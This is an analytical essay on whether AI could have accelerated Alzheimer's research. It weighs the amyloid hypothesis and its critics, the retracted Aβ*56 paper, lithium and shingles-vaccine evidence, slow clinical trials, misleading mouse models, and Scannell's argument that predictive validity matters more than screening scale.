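Trefethen treats complexity as a reason to use AI, while Amodei lists it among the things that limit AI. Both could be right. A chaotic system stays hard to predict however clever the observer is, but a disease with hundreds of causes may just be too much for one person to keep in mind. AI could help with the second kind of complexity. A hundred risk factors make 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible sets of three, and AI could pick out the combinations most worth testing, though testing them would still take a lot of experiments.

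A disease with hundreds of causes also seems unlikely to have a simple remedy unless those causes lead to the same few steps. If they do, a drug could block one of those steps whatever set off the disease. The Arc Institute hopes to find such steps. If its researchers find none, Amodei's hope of simple prevention looks much weaker.

The program adds money and data as well as AI, so it isn't quite the "clear test" of AI that Trefethen calls it. Gizmodo's *The OpenAI Foundation's New Alzheimer's Effort* stresses that the grants pay for human scientists and clinicians to do years of work. If they find a treatment, it will be difficult to tell how much AI contributed. Lithium orotate is the clearest example, because scientists have already had the idea of using it and seen promising results in mice, but no company has a reason to pay for the trials.

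The Foundation has since put more weight on data, announcing over $125 million in September 2026 for public datasets across the life sciences. In *Public Data for Health*, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) contrast biology with the parts of mathematics where AI has made new discoveries. Mathematicians can check a proof without collecting new data, but Mahajan and Trefethen expect many of the remaining breakthroughs against disease to need more observations as well as smarter models. Trefethen was already cautious in 2025, when he wrote blog posts titled "AI will not suddenly lead to an Alzheimer’s cure" and "AI could help lead to an Alzheimer’s cure" (both listed in Works in Progress' *Will AI solve medicine?*).

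### Was CRISPR waiting for an idea or for data?

CRISPR is a weaker example than Amodei suggests. In 1987 researchers in Japan noticed odd repeated sequences in the DNA of a gut bacterium, but no one knew what they did. The clue was that some of the stretches between the repeats match the DNA of viruses that attack bacteria, which nobody could see until biologists had sequenced enough of those viruses. The Spanish microbiologist Francisco Mojica found the match in 2003, and in 2007 other researchers showed by experiment that bacteria use CRISPR as an immune system. By 2012 biochemists had turned it into a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. It therefore took five to nine years, not 25, to put CRISPR to use after biologists learned what it was for.

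Part of that shorter delay does support Amodei's complaint that scientists neglect promising directions, since several journals rejected Mojica's paper before one published it in 2005. But for most of the 25 years, scientists lacked the data. An AI reader in 1990 would have had almost no virus sequences to compare. An AI researcher could have proposed sequencing more viruses, but sequencing was slow and expensive then, and nothing about the repeats suggested looking at viruses in particular.

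Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They argue that the biggest barrier to new treatments, including for Alzheimer's, is that the world economy is too small to provide the infrastructure for them. For example, no amount of medical research could have put MRI scanners in hospitals in 1925, because the scanners depend on other industries, including one that produces liquid helium in bulk.

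Amyloid scanning, which comes from Alzheimer's research itself, is a better example for Amodei's side. Pathologists had been staining plaques with dyes for decades, and PET scanners, which track radioactive substances in the body, date from the 1970s. Around 2002 researchers combined the two by making radioactive relatives of such dyes that could enter a living brain. The chemistry was difficult, but the dyes and scanners had existed for more than 20 years, so smarter chemists might well have managed it sooner. Earlier scans would have kept people without amyloid out of trials such as bapineuzumab's. Still, although better measurement helped, it took another 20 years after the first scans for a drug to succeed clearly in Phase 3.

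### Successes are a biased sample

Amodei draws his evidence from discoveries that worked, such as mRNA vaccines. There may have been hundreds of similarly small, unfashionable projects that failed. To show that ingenuity matters more than money, he would need the success rates of both small and large projects, and he doesn't give them. That some people make several major discoveries is also ambiguous evidence, because a first success brings money, equipment and good students, all of which make a second more likely.

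The same problem affects Amodei's use of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a proof of principle. Dattani cites the biologist Claus Wilke, who argues that researchers have mostly applied AI to problems where success was likely and data plentiful. AlphaFold learned from a large public collection of protein structures, but no comparable data exist on how a human brain changes over 20 years of Alzheimer's. So the fact that intelligence helped greatly with the discoveries Amodei lists is only weak evidence that it would help greatly with a disease that has resisted so many able people.

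### Which kind of AI the case depends on

Some people argue that AI could help by interpreting the data researchers already have. Costa (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Pace of Discovery*, says that the obstacle in dementia research is too much data and too few experts to make sense of it. Costa was writing for NVIDIA, which sells AI chips and is working with C-BRAIN, a group of 18 institutions that builds AI tools for dementia researchers. This seems to contradict Mahajan and Trefethen's call for more data, but both could be true if, as Amodei's essay says, biology is short of good data rather than of data in general. As a scientist, Amodei collected huge sets of protein measurements that didn't show which type of cell each protein had come from, and a smarter AI couldn't recover that information because no one had recorded it.

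An AI reader in 2010 would also have been limited, like everyone else, to the published literature, which includes only a small part of what a developer learns when its drug fails. The Foundation is now paying a project called CTD Commons to try to obtain the regulatory files of abandoned drugs, including letters to and from the FDA, and publish them. Even without such files, an AI reader might have noticed things that people missed, as with xanomeline and trospium.

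An AI used as a designer could have produced stronger antibodies or, if given the idea, a better dye for amyloid scans. But it wouldn't have found the cause of the disease, and Amodei considers not knowing the cause the main obstacle. His argument therefore depends on AI used as a researcher.

Critics reply that even this AI would need more than intelligence. Transformer's *Why AI won’t cure cancer anytime soon* lists instruments, institutions and real-world data. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* argues that trials both confirm that a drug works and help researchers learn about the disease. Amodei had already granted much of this. He accepts that scientists can't work everything out by logic and will need to repeat some experiments, but he thinks "a few tries" could be enough, partly because AI would choose better experiments and learn more from each. So the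 dispute is largely over how many rounds of testing a better researcher could skip, which matters for Alzheimer's because one round of human trials can take years.

The case is much stronger if this AI had started early, because it would have helped mainly by inventing tools, which take years to produce results. An AI researcher starting in 1995 could have tried to develop amyloid scans and blood tests sooner, and if it had succeeded, every later trial would have benefited.

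## The view that the field pursued the wrong idea, and the reply

If Alzheimer's researchers spent three decades on the wrong cause, AI as reader might have been enough to rescue the field. It would have needed the judgment to see from published work that amyloid was a bad bet, and enough influence to move money elsewhere, but no new instruments. Critics charge that amyloid does not drive the disease, and that its supporters kept money and attention from other ideas. The second charge could be true even if amyloid does drive the disease.

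### The case against amyloid

Karl Herrup, a neurobiologist at the University of Pittsburgh, has argued against the amyloid hypothesis for years. In a podcast interview with the University of Chicago (2024), he said that about 30% of people aged 75 or 80 have as much plaque as an Alzheimer's patient but think normally. Supporters of the hypothesis answer that these people are on their way to dementia. Herrup replies that after five years only half of them are developing it.

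That reply is weaker than it sounds. Supporters say the presymptomatic stage lasts 15 to 20 years, longer than the 7 to 11 years estimated from brain scans. If they are right, only a quarter to a third of people in that stage should be within five years of symptoms. Herrup's figure of one half is higher, so it is not evidence that plaques are harmless.

His argument from the drug results is better. If plaques drive the disease, removing them should at least stop it from getting worse. The approved antibodies remove most of the plaque, yet patients keep declining, only somewhat more slowly. Herrup thinks neither patients nor their doctors could detect the difference. Edo Richard, senior author of the 2026 Cochrane review, goes further in Cochrane's *Anti-amyloid Alzheimer’s drugs show no clinically meaningful effect* (2026), where he says amyloid removal and clinical benefit do not correlate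 at all.

Herrup also objects to how the field reasons. In *Fallacies in Neuroscience* (2022), he points out that finding plaques in patients does not prove that amyloid causes Alzheimer's, and neither does showing that amyloid is toxic to nerve cells or that it appears first. To illustrate the last point, he took a well-known chart of the order in which Alzheimer's markers appear and added gray hair, which also comes before dementia.

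Quadhome, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, quotes Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist with a widely read blog on drug development. Lowe recalls that when he worked on Alzheimer's in the early 1990s, he was convinced that faulty amyloid processing caused it. But after 35 years of failed therapies, his advice is "Do something else!"

Some critics think plaques are the brain's response to the real cause. In a 2026 exchange between pama and DavidSJ, two other commenters on the forum, pama compares amyloid researchers to visitors who find a bombed city and conclude that bricks caused the disaster. In this analogy, clearing the bricks saves a few people but doesn't stop the bombers. Herrup suspects that several causes act together, including amyloid, inflammation, poor handling of fats and the loss of myelin, the insulation around nerve fibers. Asked what causes the disease if amyloid doesn't,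 he says he doesn't know, and a company can't design a drug against an unknown cause.

### Did amyloid crowd out its rivals?

The critics trace the field's narrowness to the 1970s, when the new US National Institute on Aging needed a cause that would attract money. According to APM Reports (2019), the institute's leaders argued that mental decline in old age was the same disease as the rare middle-aged dementia that Alois Alzheimer had described, and told Congress that enough money would soon produce a cure. Herrup thinks those promises made it hard for funders to change course, because they would have to explain themselves to politicians and donors if amyloid turned out to be wrong.

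In 2019, Sharon Begley, a reporter for the health news site STAT, interviewed more than two dozen scientists about how the field's focus on amyloid had affected other ideas. In 1991, Ruth Itzhaki of the University of Manchester had found a herpes virus in the brains of elderly people with Alzheimer's, and nearly half a dozen journals rejected the paper. In 2004 she applied for a grant meant for unconventional research, and one reviewer lowered her score to 3 out of 10 because there was no conclusive evidence yet. Rachael Neve, who co-led early work on the APP gene, said a federal grants officer told her to collaborate with amyloid researchers or lose her funding.

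Even Dennis Selkoe of Harvard, a leading amyloid researcher, told Begley that broader research would have put the field further ahead. He blamed small budgets for the neglect of other ideas. Paul Aisen, another prominent supporter of the amyloid hypothesis, disagreed that more openness would have helped.

David Schneider-Joseph, an engineer who works in AI safety, spent six months reading the Alzheimer's literature and disputes that rival ideas were neglected. His *In Defense Of The Amyloid Hypothesis* (2025) cites a review of the drugs in trials in 2020. Among trials of drugs meant to modify the disease, only 35% in Phase 3 and 20% in Phase 2 targeted amyloid. Guth's larger count of Phase 2 and 3 trials puts amyloid's share at 31%.

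These counts refute the claim that companies tested nothing but amyloid drugs. They are much weaker evidence against the complaints in Begley's article, because by 2020 amyloid drugs had been failing for a decade, and the scientists she interviewed were mostly describing the 1990s and 2000s. The counts also ignore the size of trials. Antibody trials are unusually large, so a third of the trials could easily take well over a third of the money. Schneider-Joseph says he has no figures for basic research, where Itzhaki and Neve ran into trouble. Raymond Tesi, head of a company with a rival drug, told Begley that in 2015 about 90% of all spending on Alzheimer's research and drug development assumed amyloid was the route to success. That is an interested party's guess, but it and the trial counts could both be roughly right.

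Daniel Alkon, another scientist with a rival drug, told Begley that the field would be 10 or 15 years ahead if amyloid had not dominated it. Three of the rival treatments in her article have since had results, and all three failed:

- Alkon's own drug, bryostatin, was supposed to restore connections between nerve cells. It missed its main endpoint in a Phase 2 trial later in 2019.
- Tesi's anti-inflammatory drug, XPro1595, missed its main endpoint in a Phase 2 trial of about 200 people in 2025.
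- Valacyclovir, a herpes drug, was the first real test of Itzhaki's idea in patients. Researchers at Columbia University gave it or a placebo to 120 people with early Alzheimer's and signs of past herpes infection. After 78 weeks the treated group had worsened by about 11 points on a 70-point thinking test and the placebo group by about 7.

The failure of one drug in a trial doesn't disprove the idea behind it, though supporters of the amyloid hypothesis have used that argument as an excuse for years. The alternatives to amyloid might have produced better drugs with 20 more years of funding, but nothing so far suggests that any rejected grant application contained a working treatment.

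### What the 2006 paper did and did not support

In 2006 Sylvain Lesné of the University of Minnesota and colleagues published a paper in *Nature* about a soluble clump of amyloid that they called Aβ*56. They reported that it appeared in mice as their memory began to fail, and that injecting it into healthy young rats made them forgetful. The paper seemed to identify the form of amyloid that does the harm, and other scientists cited it more than 2,000 times. Some were skeptical from the start because they couldn't reproduce the finding, according to Georgetown University's *Allegations of fraud in Alzheimer’s disease research*.

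In December 2021 a whistleblower contacted the journalist Charles Piller, who calls the story one of the most disturbing of his career in *How Decades Of Research Misconduct Stalled An Alzheimer's Cure*, an extract from his book *Doctored*. The neuroscientist Matthew Schrag had found images in the paper that seemed to have been altered, and *Science* published Piller's investigation in July 2022. BioSpace's *Scientific Community Questions Anti-Amyloid Theory* warned that the field might have lost nearly two decades. *Nature* retracted the paper in 2024, with the agreement of every author except Lesné.

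The paper presented evidence that one particular clump, Aβ*56, causes memory loss. It could not have led the field to amyloid, because the field was already working on it. The key genetic discoveries date from the early 1990s, and the first amyloid antibody entered human trials in 2005. Lecanemab's target came from a mutation found in 2001. None of the three antibodies that won approval was designed to target Aβ*56. When the scandal broke, Schneider-Joseph went through his notes on hundreds of papers and found that it affected very few of them.

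Experts quoted in Being Patient's *Hyperbole, Misinfo*, including a senior author of the 2006 paper, also say that reporters wildly overstated the paper's importance. The senior author has an obvious interest in saying so, but the dates support the claim. The paper probably still did harm by wasting the time of laboratories that tried to build on it.

### The case for amyloid

In July 2022, Christian Haass and Selkoe addressed the charge of wasted decades in *If amyloid drives Alzheimer disease, why have anti-amyloid therapies not yet slowed*. They acknowledged that the drugs had not yet substantially slowed decline and asked whether researchers had simply picked the wrong target. Lecanemab's Phase 3 result came two months later, but the main evidence for amyloid is genetic and long predates any successful drug.

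People with Down syndrome have three copies of chromosome 21, which carries the APP gene, so they make more amyloid than usual. Schneider-Joseph reports that 15% of them have Alzheimer's by age 40 and two thirds by age 60. The chromosome carries many other genes, so this alone doesn't show that APP is responsible. But in 2006 French researchers described families who have an extra copy of APP without Down syndrome and who also get early Alzheimer's. The other mutations that cause inherited Alzheimer's also affect how the body makes amyloid.

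Schneider-Joseph writes that he knows of no serious claim that these genes act in any other way, but Jie Shen and Raymond Kelleher of Harvard made one in 2007. They proposed that mutations in the presenilin genes, which encode part of the enzyme that cuts APP, do their damage by weakening the enzyme, which nerve cells need for other jobs. Their theory might explain the effects of presenilin mutations, but it does not easily explain the disease in families whose only abnormality is an extra copy of APP.

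All of this concerns rare forms of the disease, and critics can reasonably ask whether the common form is the same. Schneider-Joseph answers that the rare and common forms share unusual details. Tau can misfold in at least eight ways in human disease, and it takes the same shape in both forms of Alzheimer's. In both, amyloid first appears in the same brain networks, and tau then spreads from the same memory regions. He argues that these similarities suggest the same cause, just as a peculiar method shared by two robberies would suggest the same robber, even if only one was caught on camera.

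More direct evidence comes from Iceland, where researchers reported in 2012 a rare variant of APP that reduces amyloid production by about 40% in cells. The variant was about five times as common in people who had reached 85 without Alzheimer's as in people with the disease. Most of the patients had the ordinary late-onset form, so the finding suggests that making less amyloid over a lifetime protects against that form too.

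Schneider-Joseph argues that plaques match symptoms poorly because amyloid does its harm indirectly, through tau. Most people develop some misfolded tau in their memory regions as they age, and it usually stays there. Amyloid makes the tau worsen and spread, and the tau then kills cells. In one study he cites, each 10-point rise on the standard scale for amyloid scans (on which 100 is typical of mild Alzheimer's dementia) made an abnormal tau scan within five years 2.7 times as likely. If he is right, we should expect people to have plaques but stay healthy for years before tau spreads, and removing amyloid after tau has spread would help only a little.

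This still sounds like the reasoning that Herrup mocked with his gray hair analogy. But randomized antibody trials have since shown that clearing amyloid also lowers markers of tau, whereas dyeing someone's hair would not change other signs of aging. Herrup was writing before the Phase 3 results for lecanemab and donanemab, which are stronger evidence against this objection than against his complaint that the benefit is small.

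The two sides even disagree about what the failed trials tested. Herrup says that over three dozen trials lowered amyloid without helping anyone. In the forum exchange, DavidSJ says that of a dozen or more amyloid therapies, only aducanumab, lecanemab and donanemab cleared plaque, and that the same three slowed decline.

Part of the conflict comes from drugs that stop the body from making amyloid rather than clearing plaques. Verubecestat cut amyloid in spinal fluid by more than 60% but did not help patients. Schneider-Joseph's essay discusses the failed antibodies but leaves out drugs like this one, which is a gap. Supporters of the amyloid hypothesis can reply that existing plaques remained, and that the enzyme verubecestat blocks has other functions in the brain, so side effects may have hidden a benefit. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has shown that it is correct.

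The AN-1792 vaccine trials complicate both sides' arguments. Researchers later examined the brains of 22 participants. Five seemed never to have had Alzheimer's plaques. Ten showed substantial clearance, but patients with almost no amyloid plaque left had still developed severe dementia, though they already had symptoms before their first dose.

A post hoc analysis of donanemab's Phase 3 trial contradicts Richard's claim that amyloid removal and benefit don't correlate. epocrates' *Lower amyloid levels after donanemab tied to slower Alzheimer's progression* (2025) summarizes it. The researchers sorted 1,582 people into ten groups by the lowest amyloid level each had reached after treatment began. Groups with less amyloid declined more slowly, and amyloid accounted for 87% of the variation among the groups on CDR-SB. That figure makes the drug look better than it should, because averaging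 over about 158 people per group hides how much individuals differ, and those who ended with little amyloid may have started with less of it and a milder disease.

The evidence that amyloid can start Alzheimer's is very strong, and the evidence that it usually does is good. But the critics have a point when they question whether removing it is a good way to treat people who already have symptoms. Schneider-Joseph accepts that other targets could work even if he is right about the cause. For example, infection might trigger amyloid, since amyloid seems to help fight microbes, and a drug against tau could act later in the disease process. So the field could have been right about amyloid and still have made a mistake by neglecting other targets.

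### A bet that could settle it

Herrup asks what result would persuade amyloid's supporters that they were wrong. If the answer is "none," he writes, they don't have a hypothesis. Schneider-Joseph answers that he would bet that by 2037 a treatment aimed only at amyloid will slow cognitive decline by at least 75% in a randomized, placebo-controlled trial. The result has to be on the endpoint chosen in advance, with a p-value below 0.001, meaning that a useless drug would do that well in fewer than one in a thousand trials.

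He says his prediction would be refuted early if a drug cleared amyloid extremely well in people at the presymptomatic stage, was safe, and made no substantial progress toward 75%. An earlier trial of solanezumab in people without symptoms failed after four and a half years, but it doesn't meet his condition because amyloid kept rising in the treated group.

He has in mind Eli Lilly's trial of donanemab in people without symptoms. Its registry entry, *A Donanemab (LY3002813) Study in Participants With Preclinical Alzheimer's Disease (TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3)*, lists a planned enrollment of 2,996 people and a completion date of November 2027.

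If the trial showed no benefit, the amyloid hypothesis would be very hard to defend. A middling result would be harder to interpret. Schneider-Joseph doesn't say how much progress counts as substantial, and the trial measures how long people go before their condition worsens, which isn't quite the same as how fast they decline. He also expects the best results from a future antibody that gets into the brain more easily than donanemab, so both sides would claim that a 35% benefit supported their view.

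### Lithium and the shingles vaccine

The OpenAI Foundation's grants include tests of two cheap treatments that drug companies have little reason to pursue. If either works, it would support the charge that the field neglected other approaches, though research on one of them, lithium, has turned out to be partly about amyloid.

In August 2025 Liviu Aron, Bruce Yankner and colleagues at Harvard published a study of lithium in *Nature*. They measured 27 metals in brain tissue from people who had died with normal thinking, mild impairment or Alzheimer's. Only lithium was significantly lower in people with mild impairment. Plaques seemed to be trapping the lithium. The researchers then fed mice a diet that halved the lithium in their brains, and the mice developed more amyloid and more abnormal tau. Small doses of lithium orotate, a form that sticks less to amyloid, prevented the damage and restored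 the animals' memory.

The lithium shortage in human brains could be a result of plaques rather than a cause of decline, and the mouse results may not carry over to people. Trials of other forms of lithium had already given mixed results. In 2009 a German-led group reported no benefit in a trial of 71 people with mild Alzheimer's, but the treatment lasted only ten weeks, too short to detect slowing in a disease that already progresses slowly. In 2011 a Brazilian trial gave 45 people with mild impairment either low doses of lithium or a placebo for a year. The treated group had less abnormal tau in their spinal fluid and did slightly better on a thinking test, but the trial was too small to settle whether lithium works.

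The evidence for the shingles vaccine comes from people rather than mice. Shingles is a painful rash caused by a relative of the virus that Itzhaki studied. Wales began offering a vaccine in September 2013, but only to people born on or after September 2, 1933. Almost nobody born a week too early got it, while 47% of those born just after the cutoff did. People born a week apart should otherwise be much the same, so the rule worked almost like a randomized trial.

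Markus Eyting, Pascal Geldsetzer and colleagues used the cutoff in a 2025 *Nature* study of the records of more than 280,000 people. Getting the vaccine reduced the chance of a dementia diagnosis over seven years by 3.5 percentage points, or about a fifth. The plausible range was 0.6 to 7.1 points. A study using a similar cutoff in Australia found a reduction of 1.8 points over about the same period.

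Chance is unlikely to explain the same result in two countries. But the study counted dementia of every kind, and the effect was much stronger in women, for reasons nobody fully understands. The vaccine also stimulates the immune system more generally, so it may not work by stopping a virus. The failure of valacyclovir is weak evidence against the vaccine finding, because that trial treated a different virus in people who were already ill.

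AI would have helped differently with lithium and the vaccine. By the late 1990s, biologists had published evidence that lithium blocks an enzyme that modifies tau, and an AI that read this work could have recommended longer trials. It could not have known that the form of lithium matters, because finding that out took new measurements and new mouse experiments. The vaccine data came from a government rule that no one had designed as an experiment. Seven years of records existed by 2020, and Geldsetzer's group released its first results in 2023. An AI might have saved two or three years, but only if it had access to those records.

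### What an AI reader would have concluded

Capable outsiders have tried to judge the amyloid hypothesis from the literature, and they disagreed. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, claimed in an online discussion that the evidence linking amyloid to Alzheimer's was all correlational. In 2022 a pseudonymous commenter who had spent five months reading about the disease pointed him to the inherited mutations and made much the same argument that Schneider-Joseph later published.

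Wentworth suspected that the genetic studies were circular. If researchers diagnose Alzheimer's by looking for plaques, mutations that produce plaques will seem to cause the disease. The worry was sensible, because he had looked up the early-1990s paper that the citation chains most often led back to, and it diagnosed Alzheimer's this way. But the commenter replied that carriers of these mutations do lose their memory, typically at around 45 and nearly always by 60. One woman who stayed healthy into her seventies was so unusual that scientists wrote a paper about her.

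Wentworth conceded that he had never looked very deeply into the research and might have missed better studies. He still wanted to know why removing amyloid did not cure anyone if amyloid caused the disease.

An AI would have settled Wentworth's point about circularity in minutes by reading more papers than he had, because doctors had published these families' histories. Reading could not have settled his other question, which was whether an antibody that cleared plaques would clearly slow decline in Phase 3. Nobody knew the answer in mid-2022. It came that September from an 18-month trial of 1,795 patients.

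The genetic evidence would probably have led a smarter AI to favor amyloid, although critics of the hypothesis tend to assume it would have agreed with them. In 1995 that evidence included the APP and presenilin mutations and the link to Down syndrome, and no rival idea had anything comparable. By 2012 the AI would also have had the Icelandic variant, which would have made it more confident in amyloid. It might have disagreed with the people in charge about how to divide the money. With no career to protect, it could have thought amyloid the most likely cause and still funded Itzhaki, because a small grant for a long shot costs little and the most likely cause may be a poor target.

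That assumes the AI would have been unbiased, but it would have learned from a literature that amyloid's supporters had helped to select. They reviewed grants and papers, so skeptics had fewer studies to publish and often published them in less prestigious journals. A model that weighted claims by how often they appeared, or by the prestige of the journal, would have treated the field's preferences as evidence. In 2015, the literature included a heavily cited *Nature* paper on Aβ*56, but many of the failed attempts to replicate its findings had never been published.

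There are ways around this. In 2009 Steven Greenberg, a Harvard neurologist, traced the citations among 242 papers on whether amyloid causes a muscle disease called inclusion body myositis. He found that four early studies supporting the idea received 94% of the citations to the original data, while six that cast doubt on it received the rest. He did this largely by hand, and an AI could do the same for every claim in the Alzheimer's literature. Image-recognition software can also catch doctored pictures. A geneticist whom Piller's book counts among amyloid's "cabal" notes on Alzforum that it has exposed fraud from decades ago.

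The same geneticist thinks that biased selection of data for publication may be the hardest kind of fraud to detect. A laboratory that runs five experiments and publishes only the one that worked leaves no altered image to find, but statistics can reveal this selection across a whole field. In 2013 Konstantinos Tsilidis and colleagues examined 4,445 published comparisons from animal studies of brain diseases, including Alzheimer's. Given the size of the studies, about 919 should have had positive results, but 1,719 did. An AI reader could have made that calculation years earlier and warned that many of the positive results were false, but someone would have had to repeat the experiments to learn which ones.

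## The view that experiments were too slow and animal tests misled

Experiments take a long time in Alzheimer's research. Mice need most of a year to grow plaques, and patients decline so gradually that doctors have to follow them for about 18 months to see whether a drug is working. On this view, the field had plenty of ideas but was slow to find out which were wrong. Nearly every drug passed its animal tests, so companies discovered their mistakes in human trials, which take years. If this view is right, a smarter AI would have helped mainly by making the tests quicker or more informative.

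### Where the years went

In 2016, *Drug development in Alzheimer's disease* examined whether a disease-modifying drug could win approval by 2025. The table uses its estimates for each stage. The 50 months for laboratory work is its 160-month total minus the other stages.

| Stage | Months | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work | 50 | Making the drug, waiting for mice to age, safety tests |
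| Phase 1 | 13 | Raising the dose step by step in a small group |
| Phase 2 | 28 | Finding patients, then treating them for about a year |
| Phase 3 | 51 | Finding many more patients, then treating them for about 18 months |
| Review | 18 | Regulators checking the evidence |

That comes to more than 13 years. The paper concluded that any drug approved by 2025 would have to be in human trials already, and lecanemab and donanemab both were.

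Only part of this time is spent waiting for a drug's effects to show, because trials also have to recruit patients. In a 2019 count of Phase 3 trials of disease-modifying drugs, Cummings and colleagues found that the average trial planned to treat each patient for 112 weeks but needed another 157 weeks to recruit everyone. For antibodies and similar drugs in Phase 3 at the start of 2025, Cummings and colleagues put treatment at 154 weeks and recruitment at 176. The treatment figure is unusually high because it includes extensions of earlier trials. Clarity AD, lecanemab's Phase 3 trial, took 42 months from start to first results, although each patient was treated for only 18 months.

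Recruitment is slow for several reasons. *Evaluating evidence-based recruitment strategies for Alzheimer's disease and related dementias* lists strict entry rules, invasive tests, frequent travel and fear of the diagnosis. Patients also need a study partner, usually a relative, to take part with them. According to *Recruitment across two decades of NIH-funded Alzheimer's disease clinical trials*, this requirement has remained even as trials have moved to people with milder symptoms. Hospitals and clinics also don't get much practice, since about 80% of the sites in the 2025 count were in only one Alzheimer's trial.

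Better organization could shorten much of this. RTI International, a research institute, estimated in a working draft that better infrastructure could cut the cost of developing an Alzheimer's drug by 65%. AI can help too, for example by searching medical records for people who qualify for trials. *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials* (Perrigo, 2026) describes Formation Bio, a company that uses AI to speed up trials. But none of this requires an AI smarter than the people who run trials now, and someone still has to persuade patients' relatives to take days off work for the visits.

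Treatment time is harder to cut, because a trial of a drug that slows decline has to last until the placebo group gets worse. Cummings and colleagues found that Phase 2 trials from 2002 to 2012 averaged 20 weeks for drugs that treat symptoms and 48 weeks for disease-modifying drugs.

The delays also add up, because researchers often need the result of one trial to design the next. Eli Lilly's first two Phase 3 trials of the antibody solanezumab failed in 2012, but people with mild disease seemed to benefit. The company started a third trial in 2013, only in people with mild disease and confirmed amyloid, and it failed in late 2016. A good statistician might have doubted that benefit from the start, but settling the question took four years and 2,129 patients.

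### What the mice had and what they lacked

Animal tests are supposed to prevent such failures by eliminating bad drugs early. Ordinary mice are no use for this, because they don't develop plaques. In 1995 Dora Games and colleagues at Athena Neurosciences, a California company, reported a mouse that did. They had given it a human APP gene with a mutation from a family with inherited Alzheimer's, along with a stretch of DNA that made its nerve cells produce far more of the protein than normal. Plaques appeared at six to nine months. A year later Karen Hsiao's group in Minnesota described another such mouse, which had memory problems as well as plaques. (Hsiao, now Karen Ashe, was later a senior author of the retracted 2006 paper, which used these mice.)

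These mice developed amyloid, but not tangles of tau like those in patients, and most of their nerve cells survived. One likely reason is that the added gene affects only amyloid. Another is that adult mice make fewer forms of tau than adult humans do. A third is that mice live for only about two years, while in people tau seems to spread many years after amyloid starts to build up.

Researchers could produce tangles by adding a mutated human tau gene, and in 2003 a California group combined tau and amyloid mutations in one mouse. But no known tau mutation causes Alzheimer's, and the ones they used come from families with a different disease, frontotemporal dementia. The early mice also made so much APP that the excess might have caused some of their symptoms. In 2014 Takaomi Saido's group in Japan solved this problem by editing the mouse's own APP gene, so that the animal made normal amounts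 of APP. These mice have plaques but still no tangles.

A mouse with plaques is most like a person with inherited Alzheimer's who has no symptoms yet. If amyloid does its harm through tau, as Schneider-Joseph argues, clearing amyloid from such a mouse removes the cause before most of the damage occurs. The same treatment in a 72-year-old with dementia comes after tau has spread and many cells have died. Success in the mouse was therefore weak evidence that a treatment would help the patients in most trials.

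The AN-1792 vaccine is an early example. In 1999 Dale Schenk and colleagues reported that young mice given the vaccine developed almost no plaques, and that it reduced them in older mice. Those results gave no sign of the brain inflammation that stopped the human trial. Semagacestat lowered amyloid in mice, but patients who took it did worse than those on placebo.

Testing whether antibodies reduced amyloid in mice couldn't help a company choose between bapineuzumab, solanezumab and lecanemab. Mouse versions of all three did, but only lecanemab later succeeded in Phase 3. One reason bapineuzumab failed is that patients couldn't safely take as much of it as the mice had, because higher doses caused brain swelling.

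Miziak, Pluta and Czuczwar (2026), in *Current Possible Newer Pharmacological Treatment Options for Alzheimer's Disease*, also write that human trials of newer drugs meant to improve thinking generally did not confirm promising laboratory results. Other fields have the same problem. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* cites an analysis in which only about a third of highly cited animal findings held up in randomized human trials. But most of the other findings had never been tested in such a trial, so the true failure rate was probably lower than two-thirds.

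For most of this period researchers couldn't measure how misleading the mice were, because checking how well an animal test predicts results in patients requires some drugs that work in patients. *Evaluation of animal models of neurobehavioral disorders* points out that where a disease has only a few weakly effective drugs, there is almost nothing to check the animals against. Alzheimer's had no clear disease-modifying success until 2022. An AI reading the research could have seen from the biology that the mice were incomplete models of the disease, as many scientists did, but it could not have calculated how much to discount their results.

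### Why a slightly better test can beat a much bigger search

Jack Scannell, a former neuroscientist and drug-industry analyst, thinks poor tests explain much of what has gone wrong with drug development in general. In 2012 he and his colleagues named a long decline in the industry's productivity "Eroom's law." (Eroom is Moore backward, after Moore's law, the observation that computer chips improve exponentially.) From 1950 to 2010, the number of new drugs approved in the US per inflation-adjusted billion dollars of research spending halved about every nine years, falling about a hundredfold overall.

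The industry's tools improved greatly during the same years. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) notes that DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster, and that a chemist's yearly output of drug-like molecules rose about 800-fold in the 1980s and 1990s. If drug discovery depended mainly on how many molecules companies could make and test, new drugs should have become much cheaper to develop.

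Their explanation is predictive validity, or how well results in a laboratory model agree with results in patients. They measure it as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement.

Suppose a company runs many candidates through a laboratory test and takes the top scorer into human trials. Suppose also that test scores and true usefulness to patients both follow bell curves, with each measured in standard deviations above the average. Then the top scorer's true usefulness is, on average, its test score multiplied by the correlation between the two. The table shows the result.

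| Candidates tested | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 1.62 | 1.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.77 | 1.16 | 1.93 | 2.31 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.97 | 1.46 | 2.43 | 2.92 |

When a test is poor, raising its correlation with results in patients from 0.2 to 0.3 helps as much as testing a thousand times as many candidates. Very high scores are rare, so the best of a million candidates scores only about 50% higher than the best of 1,000 (about 4.9 standard deviations above average, compared with 3.2). Going from 0.2 to 0.3 is also a 50% increase. The advantage is smaller with a better test, but going from 0.5 to 0.6 still helps slightly more than testing ten times as many candidates.

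Scannell and Bosley reached similar results with a fuller model, in which a gain of 0.1 in correlation could outweigh testing 10 or even 100 times more candidates. In one case, where a tenth of the candidates were good, a company had to screen 14 candidates for each good one it found if it used a single test with a correlation of 0.9, and 70 if it used three poorer tests in a row, each with a correlation of 0.6.

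Some real cases fit this view. *Predictive validity in drug discovery* (Scannell, Bosley and colleagues) reports that companies found more antibacterial drugs in the 1930s by testing a few hundred compounds in infected animals than they did around 2000 by testing about 10 million against isolated bacterial proteins. Testing in live animals was slower, but it showed whether a drug could cure an infection.

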